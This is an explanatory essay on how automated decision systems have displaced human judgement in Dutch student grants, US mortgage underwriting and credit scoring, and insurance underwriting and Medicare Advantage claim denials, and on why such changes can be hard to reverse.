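# How AI Displaces Human Judgement in Governing Institutions, and Why the Change Can Be Hard to Reverse

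## What it means for an institution to hand over judgement

Lenders, insurers, benefit agencies, courts and road safety regulators make decisions about individual people, such as who gets a mortgage, whose claim is honest and who may drive. Traditionally, their staff judged each case. These institutions have since passed a growing share of this work to automated systems, meaning any software that decides or recommends, from fixed rules and points scores to machine learning and language models. They often do so because the system does better than the staff on the figures that managers, courts or ministers use to assess the institution. Human judgement can then shrink gradually, without anyone deciding to abolish it, and bringing it back can be expensive.

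Judgement here means deciding a particular case by weighing its facts, with freedom to depart from a rule or score. Discretion is that freedom, whether the law grants it or office practice merely tolerates it. An official can have discretion without ever exercising judgement, for instance by approving whatever the software recommends. An aggregate metric summarises performance over many cases, such as a default rate or crashes per million miles.

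The handover often follows roughly these steps. An institution brings in a system to help its staff. Someone compares the staff with the system on an aggregate metric, and the system scores better. Managers then start asking staff to justify each override, meaning a decision to replace the system's output in a particular case, but don't ask them to explain agreement. Staff override the system less often. Once they mostly agree with it, there seem to be too many of them, with too much training for the work they do, so the institution cuts both posts and training. A person may still sign each decision, but only as a formality, because they lack the time or knowledge to do much else. Some institutions skip steps, and some stop halfway.

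### Student grants in the Netherlands

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes one agency's passage through almost the whole sequence. Until the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided who deserved a grant and how large it should be. They knew most of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student needed no help.

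The first computers mainly stored records and printed letters. But each step that the department automated forced it to standardise the step before. Printed decisions needed fixed categories, the categories needed a standard method of assessment, and the method determined which facts to collect. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act specified the assessment in detail, form processors replaced the officers, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected to the outcome. Ten years later applicants were starting to enter their own data, and the form processors were disappearing too.

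Dutch speeding fines went through the same change in a single step. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine. The system introduced that year relied on cameras, a central collection agency and fixed amounts, and drivers no longer got a reduction even if they could prove that a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis attribute the change partly to growing numbers of applicants and partly to a feedback loop in which computer systems increase the pressure to centralise offices and formalise the law, which in turn makes further computerisation easier. They also point out that some discretion survived but moved to system designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant. An administrative court later rejected the designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses. The designers' power is different from the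 power the officers lost. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) observes that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, whereas a rule in code applies to everybody until someone rewrites it.

### Advising, deciding in practice, deciding in law

In the Dutch case, we can distinguish three arrangements that people often confuse. A machine advises when a person weighs the case, treats the output as one consideration among others, and sometimes departs from it. A machine decides in practice when a person signs but almost always agrees with the output, as the grant officers did in the early 1980s. A machine decides in law when its output takes legal effect without any human act, as happened after 1986.

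An AI system that only advises staff still changes what they do. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, found many tools that help staff prioritise work. Analysts still choose whether to investigate or dismiss a flagged case, but the software has already influenced which cases get their attention.

Decision in practice is the hardest of the three to recognise, because on paper it looks like advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the usual reasons why a person becomes a "rubber stamp": too little time, context or skill, and the comfort of being able to blame the computer. The software's design can also encourage this. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool called IPIC that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to *Automating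 the hostile environment*, which draws on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In a reply quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, the Home Office insists that the tool only recommends, and says that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance.

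Both descriptions could be accurate. The important facts are how often officials reject a recommendation, in which cases, and whether they were right to. A low override rate proves little by itself, because officials would also rarely override a system that was nearly always correct.

Poland shows that the process can stop. Its job centres used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. But the job centres still had their staff, who disliked the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The human rights commissioner referred the profiling system to the Constitutional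 Court, and the government decided to scrap it.

### Why institutions have good reason to start

Institutions can have good reason to hand over judgement, because a simple statistical rule can predict about as well as experts do. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules better predict outcomes such as whether a parolee will reoffend. The earliest study he found, which Recht (2025) retells in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners who came before the Illinois parole board 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the scores. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, while Burgess's sum was right 86% of the time.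 When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the sum gave a prediction for every prisoner.

Later work mostly found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Experience did not improve the experts' relative performance, and access to interviews made it worse. Recht reports a similar split from Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), who found that 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistics and 10% favoured clinical judgement.

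Even a crude rule can predict better than human judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of predicting the ratings that psychology students at the University of Oregon would later get from their teachers. The admissions committee's own assessments had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none, though Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 of the 111 students. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college had a correlation of 0.38. Putting the three figures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48.

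Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are poor at combining what they find. In a study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their codings did predict survival. The formula still depended on the doctors' expertise. It replaced only the last step, the overall rating, which is the step that an institution thinks of as the decision.

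Recht's explanation makes the result seem less impressive. Suppose that 100 loan applicants have identical files and 80 of them will repay. Anyone who has only the file must treat all 100 alike, so if the score is the share of correct predictions, the best prediction is that all of them will repay. Counting past cases produces that prediction, provided the future resembles the past. An expert can match it but can beat it only with information that the file leaves out. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice to score by an average largely determines which method wins.

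Meehl knew that experts do see exceptions that a statistical table misses. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He proposed recording each time experts claim to have spotted an exception, and ignoring them if they are wrong more often than the table. This is a fair demand, and roughly the same as the rule that staff must justify an override.

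The finding is limited to questions with a short list of possible answers, where expert and formula get the same data. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes world politics as a field where data are hard to quantify and people still do most of the forecasting. Results from the courts are mixed. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that laypeople predicted as well as an algorithm under the conditions of an earlier experiment, but less well than algorithms on three other datasets. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which a pretrial risk score's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges acting alone, and were needlessly harsh about cash bail. Rules also become less accurate as populations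 change, so a rule that outperforms experts when it is adopted may not do so ten years later. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

More questions now suit a machine, because language models can read the reports and letters that once needed a person. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that competent-looking judgement now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking it still takes a lot. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, proposes leaving questions of fact to machines and conflicts of values to people. That division is sensible for his examples of cancer diagnosis and immigration policy, but many official decisions involve both facts and values. Dutch grant officers, for example, had to decide whether a student's parents were "unwilling to pay", which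 depends on facts about the parents and on a view of what parents owe.

The case for automation rests on consistency as well as accuracy. Like cases should get like treatment, which the student who could sew did not get. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the conflicting demands on judges and social workers, whom people expect to apply rules evenly and also to respond to circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee. Sparks and Jayaram, as summarised in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), firmly favour the rules. They say automation frees citizens from the arbitrary will of officials and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. Their argument is weakest on how to decide which cases are alike. Software treats two cases as alike when their recorded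 facts match, and the missing road sign was not recorded.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI to begin with. For a manager whose system already outperforms the staff, this is an argument for taking the staff out of the decision.

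### What an average can hide

A hypothetical office handles 1,000 cases a year, of which 950 are of a common type and 50 are rare. The same arithmetic applies to other figures.

| | Common cases (950) | Rare cases (50) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff errors | 95 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| System errors | 38 (4%) | 30 (60%) | 68 (6.8%) |

The system makes about a third fewer errors overall, but it is six times worse for people with rare cases, with an error rate of 60%. On a yes-or-no question, that is worse than tossing a coin. This can happen when a sign means the opposite in rare cases of what it usually does. For example, irregular payments into a bank account may usually mean undeclared work, but for a few claimants they may mean that relatives are repaying a loan.

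Even a careful office can miss this problem, because the total error count is accurate and has fallen. To find it, someone has to identify the rare cases as a group, label them and count their errors separately. The office could then give the common cases to the system and the rare ones to staff. That would produce 38 errors on common cases and 5 on rare ones, and the total of 43 is lower than either the system or staff would achieve alone. But this works only if the office can recognise a rare case when it arrives and staff can still handle it.

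### What can keep the system in place

Suppose the office discovers its mistake after ten years and wants people to decide the rare cases again. The remaining staff may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. They may also suffer from deskilling, the loss of a human ability through lack of practice or training once a machine does the work. Their error rate could then be higher than the 10% that justified bringing them back.

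Other obstacles are structural rather than psychological. Path dependence means that earlier choices make later options easier or harder, so history affects which one an institution chooses. The office, for example, would find it harder to go back because it has dropped its training course and designed its forms around the software. Increasing returns arise when each adoption makes an option more attractive to the next adopter, for example because neighbouring agencies that use the same system can exchange data. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Some writers fear that many such handovers together could leave people with little say over their own societies, a concern known as gradual disempowerment.

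An office that keeps a system for decades is not necessarily locked in, because the system may still be the best option available. Determining which is true requires evidence about the alternatives and about how difficult or expensive it would be to switch to them.

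## Mortgage lending: how credit scores replaced underwriters' judgement

American mortgage lenders have used statistical systems to assess borrowers for three decades, long enough to have gone through most of the steps described above. Before that, an underwriter decided whether a loan was a good risk. The underwriter read the application, the credit report, the proof of income and savings and the valuation of the house, compared them with written guidelines, and considered whether the borrower's strengths made up for any weaknesses. The job also involved some investigation. Patricia Arvielo, president of the lender New American Funding, told the trade paper National Mortgage News that staff who underwrite a loan by hand still go back to borrowers several times for receipts, to trace where the money came from.

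Underwriters often rejected applicants over a single major negative, whatever their other strengths, according to a post on Credit Slips, a blog about credit and bankruptcy (*Automated Underwriting*). Underwriting was also slow. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) report in *Automated Underwriting* that when falling interest rates led many Americans to refinance in 1992 and 1993, a loan took two months on average to close. Around the same time, research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston on racial discrimination in lending led to calls for more objective decisions.

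Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies founded by the federal government, could change how the whole mortgage market worked. They buy mortgages from lenders and sell investors securities backed by them, so their rules determine which loans a lender can easily sell. Freddie Mac introduced a system called Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter. A lender enters the details of the borrower and the loan. The system estimates the risk of default from the records of past mortgages, weighing the application's strengths against its weaknesses, and returns a rating. Loan Prospector took about two minutes and rated most applications either "accept" or "caution".

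Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in its first year and 40,000 applications a day by 2003. Credit Slips estimates that by 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through Loan Prospector, Desktop Underwriter or a lender's own automated system.

Officially, these systems are only advisory. A lender could refuse an applicant whom Loan Prospector rated "accept" and lend to one it rated "caution". But a lender that ignored a caution might have to keep the loan and bear the loss if the borrower stopped paying. Journalists at News 12, an American broadcaster, concluded that software in reality makes the decisions officially made by lending officers. The European Union's highest court has taken a similar view of credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

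### The same loans, rated by people and by software

In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), Freddie Mac's own researchers, Gates, Perry and Zorn, tested whether the software was fit for this role. They took nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought from a major lender as part of an affordable housing initiative. Underwriters had assessed these loans by hand. The researchers ran them through reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind on their payments by mid-2001.

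Gates and Zorn published the results again in a 2003 paper with Waldron, which split the loans into four groups according to whether the underwriters and the software had each rated them "accept" or "caution". The comparison below combines these groups, with 1.00 as the delinquency rate of all the loans together.

| Rated by | Share rated "accept" | Delinquency among "accept" loans | Delinquency among "caution" loans |
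|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The underwriters' ratings were practically useless for this purpose. Borrowers they accepted fell behind slightly more often than borrowers they had doubts about.

When underwriters and the software disagreed, the software better predicted which borrowers would fall behind. Underwriters doubted nearly half of the loans that the 1995 version accepted, or about a fifth of the whole sample. These borrowers fell behind at only about a fifth of the average rate. Borrowers whom underwriters accepted and the software did not, over a quarter of the sample, fell behind at 1.75 times the average rate.

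Still, the comparison puts the underwriters at a disadvantage. The sample contains only loans that the lender made, so if underwriters had correctly turned away the worst applicants, these figures would not show it. The loans also came from a special programme for affordable housing, where the usual guidelines may have worked poorly. The 2000 version of the software came out six years after the last of these loans was made, so its result is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

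Acceptances rose from 44.8% to 87.4% partly through better prediction and partly because the 2000 version let through more risk. The loans it accepted went wrong more than three times as often as those the 1995 version accepted. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade newsletter, quotes in Loan Prospector's favour a report which argues that better prediction allows risk managers to set a more lenient standard. People still had to judge how much risk was acceptable, but a few people at Freddie Mac now did so for every lender that used the system, whereas underwriters had once done it file by file.

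Freddie Mac also had a lot to gain from the result. Its employees wrote the 2003 paper using its proprietary data, which makes the study hard for outsiders to repeat. The Freddie Mac Foundation sponsored the report that Inside Mortgage Finance quotes, at a time when the US housing department was investigating whether the two companies' systems had hurt minority homebuyers. Inside Mortgage Finance also said the 2002 study could affect new class-action lawsuits against both companies. The figures agree with the wider research on statistical prediction, and these concerns don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

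### Wider access and lower costs

Defenders of automated underwriting say it brought in borrowers the old rules had excluded. Gates, Perry and Zorn found that Loan Prospector predicted default better than underwriters did for both minority and non-minority families, and that each improved version accepted more applicants, particularly minority applicants. The 2003 paper extended the work to low- and moderate-income households. When the researchers ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of the software, the acceptance rate for these households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version, which accepted 90% of other households.

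The software could also separate good risks from bad within the lower-income group. The tenth of these borrowers with the worst scores fell behind on their payments more than 100 times as often as the tenth with the best.

Whether the software itself increased lending is less certain. In poorer neighbourhoods, a fairly high rather than fairly low level of Loan Prospector use was associated with an approval rate 5.7 percentage points higher, after adjustment for credit scores, competition between lenders and other factors. In richer neighbourhoods the difference was close to zero. But Gates and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, with lenders sending more applications through the system where they already expected approvals.

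The savings are easier to believe. According to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002), a Fannie Mae study found that retail lenders who used automated underwriting from the first meeting with the customer saved about $1,300 per loan. Decisions that had taken days or weeks now took minutes. Fannie Mae sold one of these systems, but lenders' rapid adoption suggests they saw savings too.

The benefits did not reach everyone. Credit Slips describes a study of one bank's in-house system, which turned down more low- and moderate-income applicants than manual underwriting did. Automated systems of that period also ignored rent and utility payments, and they could not assess people with little or no credit history. Gates and colleagues say that such applicants were likely to end up with a manual underwriter or without a mortgage. The 1,000-loan comparison ended in 2001, before American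 house prices fell later that decade, so it could not test how the software's more generous standards would hold up in a housing crash. The software was not solely to blame for that crash, since lenders typically still underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand.

### What happened to the underwriters

Some lenders still have people assess applicants with unusual finances. Fifth Third Bancorp, an American bank, sends loans that its automated system cannot process to an "exception desk", and the hardest cases go to the head of its mortgage business. Arvielo found that loans to Hispanic borrowers were getting stuck with underwriters who didn't understand their circumstances, and set up a separate team of 20 experienced underwriters to assess these loans by hand.

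Such people have become hard to find. Brian Simons, head of the mortgage services company Altavera, told National Mortgage News that few good manual underwriters were left after the financial crisis. Many younger underwriters had only ever worked with automated systems. This evidence is testimony from people in the trade, not a count of underwriters or a test of their skill. Arvielo's low figure for late payments, 0.06% of the portfolio, doesn't measure that skill either, because it covers all of the company's loans and not just those the special team approved. But lack of practice is a plausible explanation for the shortage, since underwriters learn by working through difficult files and most files no longer reach them in a form that requires this work.

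The remaining manual work may shrink further. Fannie Mae extended Desktop Underwriter to some borrowers who lack conventional credit but can show a record of rent or other regular payments. Arvielo welcomed such efforts but thought the programme's limits on debt and deposits were too strict. The extension helps the borrowers who qualify, but it also removes files that new underwriters might have learned from.

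Staff learned other skills instead. A lender paid about $20 to put an application through Loan Prospector and could resubmit it up to 15 times, changing the size of the loan or the down payment. A good employee could learn which changes would turn a "caution" into an "accept". Staff also still had to check the information they entered, and Credit Slips warns that the system's recommendation is worthless if they miss fraud or skip the checks. Both tasks take skill, but neither involves deciding whether the borrower is likely to repay.

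### One score for nearly thirty years

A credit score is a single number that summarises a person's record of borrowing, whereas the underwriting systems Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector assess the whole application, including the house and the borrower's income. For nearly 30 years Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to supply one particular score, Classic FICO, from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO). Lenders get a score for each borrower from each of the three national credit bureaus and use the middle one. If several people apply together, the lender uses the lowest of their middle scores.

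Work on a replacement for Classic FICO began in 2014, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). In 2018 Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act, which required the two companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving other scores. In 2022 the agency approved FICO 10T, from the existing supplier, and VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three credit bureaus own, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026). Both scores use data on how a person's debts have changed over time and can include rent payments. FHFA considers both more predictive of default than Classic FICO.

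FHFA planned to require both new scores on every loan starting at the end of 2025. In January 2025, after objections from the industry, it postponed the change indefinitely. On July 8 its new director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could choose VantageScore instead of Classic FICO, "effective today". In November Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still not accepting it, as Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* reported.

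The immediate obstacle was pricing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend partly on the credit score, and the fee tables were based on Classic FICO. A score of 700 on one model may not represent the same risk as 700 on another. In *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, Bolivar (2026) cites an executive who described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Until the companies published fees for the new score, lenders could not know what a loan would cost.

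Investors also needed records of how loans with a given new score had turned out before they could value the securities. They had years of such records for Classic FICO. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published past VantageScores for tens of millions of loans in July 2024, but didn't publish the equivalent data for FICO 10T until July 2026, partly because they only agreed terms for publication with FICO in December 2025. Fannie Mae (2026) also had to add fields to the files investors receive on securities that pass them some of the default risk, and scheduled the change for October 2026. In November the rating agency Fitch was still asking the industry how it should rate loans with scores other than Classic FICO, according to Informative Research's *Fitch Seeks Feedback on Rating Loans With Alternative Scores*.

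These obstacles reinforced one another. Each lender, investor and software company that built its work around Classic FICO gave others more reason to do the same, an example of increasing returns. This also put FICO in a strong position. Pulte says the company has raised its price per score by 1,800% since 2020, and a lenders' trade group claimed in 2025 that the price had risen 700% over three years. Both are critics of FICO and their figures differ, but customers who could easily switch would be unlikely to accept an increase close to either.

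Introducing a rival may not solve this. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected that Pulte's order made VantageScore compete with FICO's old score while FICO's newer one was still unavailable. Wu feared that this could drive FICO out of the market and weaken competition. The credit bureaus that own VantageScore also supply the records both companies use to calculate their scores.

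### The change in 2026

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac finally began a limited rollout of VantageScore in April 2026. MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported 21 approved lenders, while Bolivar describes a pilot of 50. On September 9 they opened the rollout to all their lenders. At first, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a borrower's VantageScore before looking up the fee. For loans settled or issued from October 1, the same fee table applied to both scores without the subtraction.

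Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports that VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages then rose from 5% in September to over 20% in October. The figures are the company's own, and one month's increase doesn't establish a trend, particularly as the company had reported about 9% for May to August. But the timing suggests that access and fees had held lenders back at least as much as doubts about the score.

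Some lenders have doubts. In *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026), Melissa Cohn, an executive at William Raveis Mortgage with 44 years in the industry, says the company will stick to FICO, which Cohn considers more conservative, until forced to change. The new rules give some grounds for caution, because a lender can choose the score loan by loan and, with one fee table for the different scores, has a reason to pick whichever is higher. The Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, will accept both newer scores from January 2027 but has ruled out this option. According to Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026), if a lender submits several kinds of score for a borrower, the lowest counts.

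Classic FICO is still in use, and as of October 2026 FHFA had set no date for retiring it. A plan announced on November 24 sets a target of full adoption of FICO 10T by September 2028, ten years after the Act and six years after the score was approved. Lenders still depend on FICO's arrangements. On December 1, The Mortgage Collaborative (2026), a network of lenders, published a request for FICO to delay a change in how it charges for scores, because contracts were unfinished and lenders' software would not be ready by January.

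### Locked in to a score, or to scoring

The persistence of Classic FICO fits the definition of lock-in well. Better scores existed in 2022, according to the regulator's own tests, but most lenders could not use even one of them until four years later, and that change required an Act of Congress and an order from the regulator.

Dependence on scoring itself is harder to classify, since lenders may keep it simply because it works better. Manual underwriting costs more and, on Freddie Mac's evidence, predicts default less well. That evidence is more than 20 years old, however, and the comparison would be hard to repeat because skilled manual underwriters are now scarce.

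The reforms have made lenders less dependent on one score without reducing the use of scores. Desktop Underwriter dropped its minimum credit score in November 2025 because it assesses a borrower's credit history directly. But lenders must still request scores for every borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. The newer scores also allow automated systems to assess more people. VantageScore needs only one month of credit history, whereas Classic FICO needs at least six. Borrowers whose loans are underwritten by hand cannot benefit from this, because lenders must still use only Classic FICO for those loans, according to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026).

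## Insurance: automated underwriting and claims decisions

Mortgage lenders usually require borrowers to insure the house, so a buyer approved by lending software still needs an insurer to agree to cover it. Similarly, most countries make drivers carry liability cover, and hospitals rarely let an uninsured surgeon operate. People who cannot get insurance therefore often cannot do things that are otherwise legal. In practice, insurers govern conduct by refusing some risks and setting prices and conditions for the others.

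Insurance underwriting means deciding whether to cover someone, at what price and on what terms. Insurers judge the results largely by the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $80 million in claims has a loss ratio of 80%, leaving $20 million for staff, commissions and profit. The weakness of this metric is that refusing an honest claim improves it as much as refusing a fraudulent one of the same size.

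### From application to offer

A life insurance underwriter traditionally read the application alongside a doctor's report and the results of blood and urine tests, which could take weeks. In the automated version, which insurers call accelerated underwriting, the applicant answers health questions online and lets the insurer look up other records. In the United States these often include prescriptions, driving offences and earlier applications to other insurers. Software first applies fixed rules, for example by setting aside anyone above a certain age or anyone who wants an unusually large policy. A statistical model then estimates the risk of death, and the software uses the estimate to set a price. If the risk looks clear enough, the applicant gets an offer within minutes and no underwriter sees the file. An underwriter reviews the remaining applications and can still ask for the blood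 test.

Property insurance works similarly but starts from the address. The insurer looks up the building's age and past claims, checks flood or wildfire maps, and may buy aerial photographs and use image-recognition software to grade the roof. The underwriting software then quotes a price, declines the application, or refers it to a human underwriter.

Underwriters can correct only the files they receive, so if the software overcharges someone whose records look ordinary, no underwriter will notice. Some life insurers guard against undercharging by putting a random sample of the applicants the software would accept through full underwriting and comparing the results. This also preserves human judgement as a standard for checking the software, which mortgage lenders have largely lost.

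Regulators mostly count companies and systems rather than applicants, so their figures are a poor guide to how many people get a decision without an underwriter. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, reported in 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority measured automation more directly, finding that 55% of AI uses across British finance involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. But a single use might cover ten applicants or ten million, and older systems built on fixed rules may not count as AI.

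### Why one insurer's software forces the others to follow

Suppose an insurer charges all 1,000 of its customers the same price because its underwriters cannot cheaply tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. A rival buys software that can do so. Both insurers aim for a loss ratio of 80%.

| | 500 low-risk customers | 500 high-risk customers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per person | $600 | $1,400 |
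| First insurer's price | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Rival's price | $750 | $1,750 |

Low-risk customers can save $500 by switching, and 400 of them do. The first insurer now has 600 customers who pay $750,000 in premiums and make $760,000 in claims, so its loss ratio has risen from 80% to 101%. To get back to 80% it must charge about $1,583, which drives away the remaining low-risk customers. Having lost half its customers, it must then charge $1,750, the same price the rival charges high-risk people.

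The first insurer could have matched the rival by hiring more underwriters. But an extra $75 of underwriter time per application would raise the price for low-risk customers by 10%, and those are the customers it needs to keep. Its managers might therefore have to buy the software even if they value human judgement.

Total claims are still $1 million. The software has lowered prices for low-risk customers by raising them for high-risk customers, some of whom may now go without cover. The competitive pressure is weaker where customers rarely compare prices, and the law can remove much of it. For instance, American insurers may not charge sick people more for an individual health plan. But an insurer that cannot charge riskier customers more can still improve its loss ratio by paying fewer claims.

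### What plaintiffs allege about nH Predict, and what investigators found

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover and receives a set payment per member. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The fiercest disputes are over care after a hospital stay, especially in skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or therapy while they recover.

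In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over nH Predict, a prediction tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses to manage nursing-facility stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, the families allege that the tool's rigid predictions of how much care a patient should need override doctors, and that it has a 90% error rate. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

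The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour, not an error rate for all denials. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would have appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180, and the other 99,800 would have gone unreviewed.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool very differently. The company says nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed staff) may approve care but not deny it. If they have doubts, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on the tool. Coordinators also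 use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies to stay.

Even on this account, the tool influences decisions by helping to determine when a stay is reviewed. A review on day 15 can end a stay that nobody would have questioned until day 25, even if the physician judges the case honestly and independently. Staff incentives could matter even more. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week had a personal reason not to approve it.

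*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In one internal test, a model made reviews faster and also increased denials. Meeting minutes attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, since a more thorough review can find more reasons to refuse. Independent doctors could have tested this explanation by examining the extra denials.

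*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests from June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for denials by naviHealth. UnitedHealth's own plans reversed 99.7%, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

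Out of 1,000 requests, then, insurers would deny 120, and patients would appeal about 22 of the denials and win about 21. Some of the reversals may have depended on new paperwork, but initial denials that are overturned this often on appeal are hard to defend. Many of the roughly 98 denials that patients didn't appeal might also be wrong, or patients might not have appealed them because they were correct.

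These findings are strong evidence against UnitedHealth's denials but much weaker evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the month the inspector general studied. naviHealth also refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, and a federal magistrate judge has accepted that the company does not use nH Predict for either. People can also increase denials without software. At Humana, another large insurer, denials for long-term hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions that stressed the expense of such care. The Senate staff could not establish how far Humana used automation to deny care.

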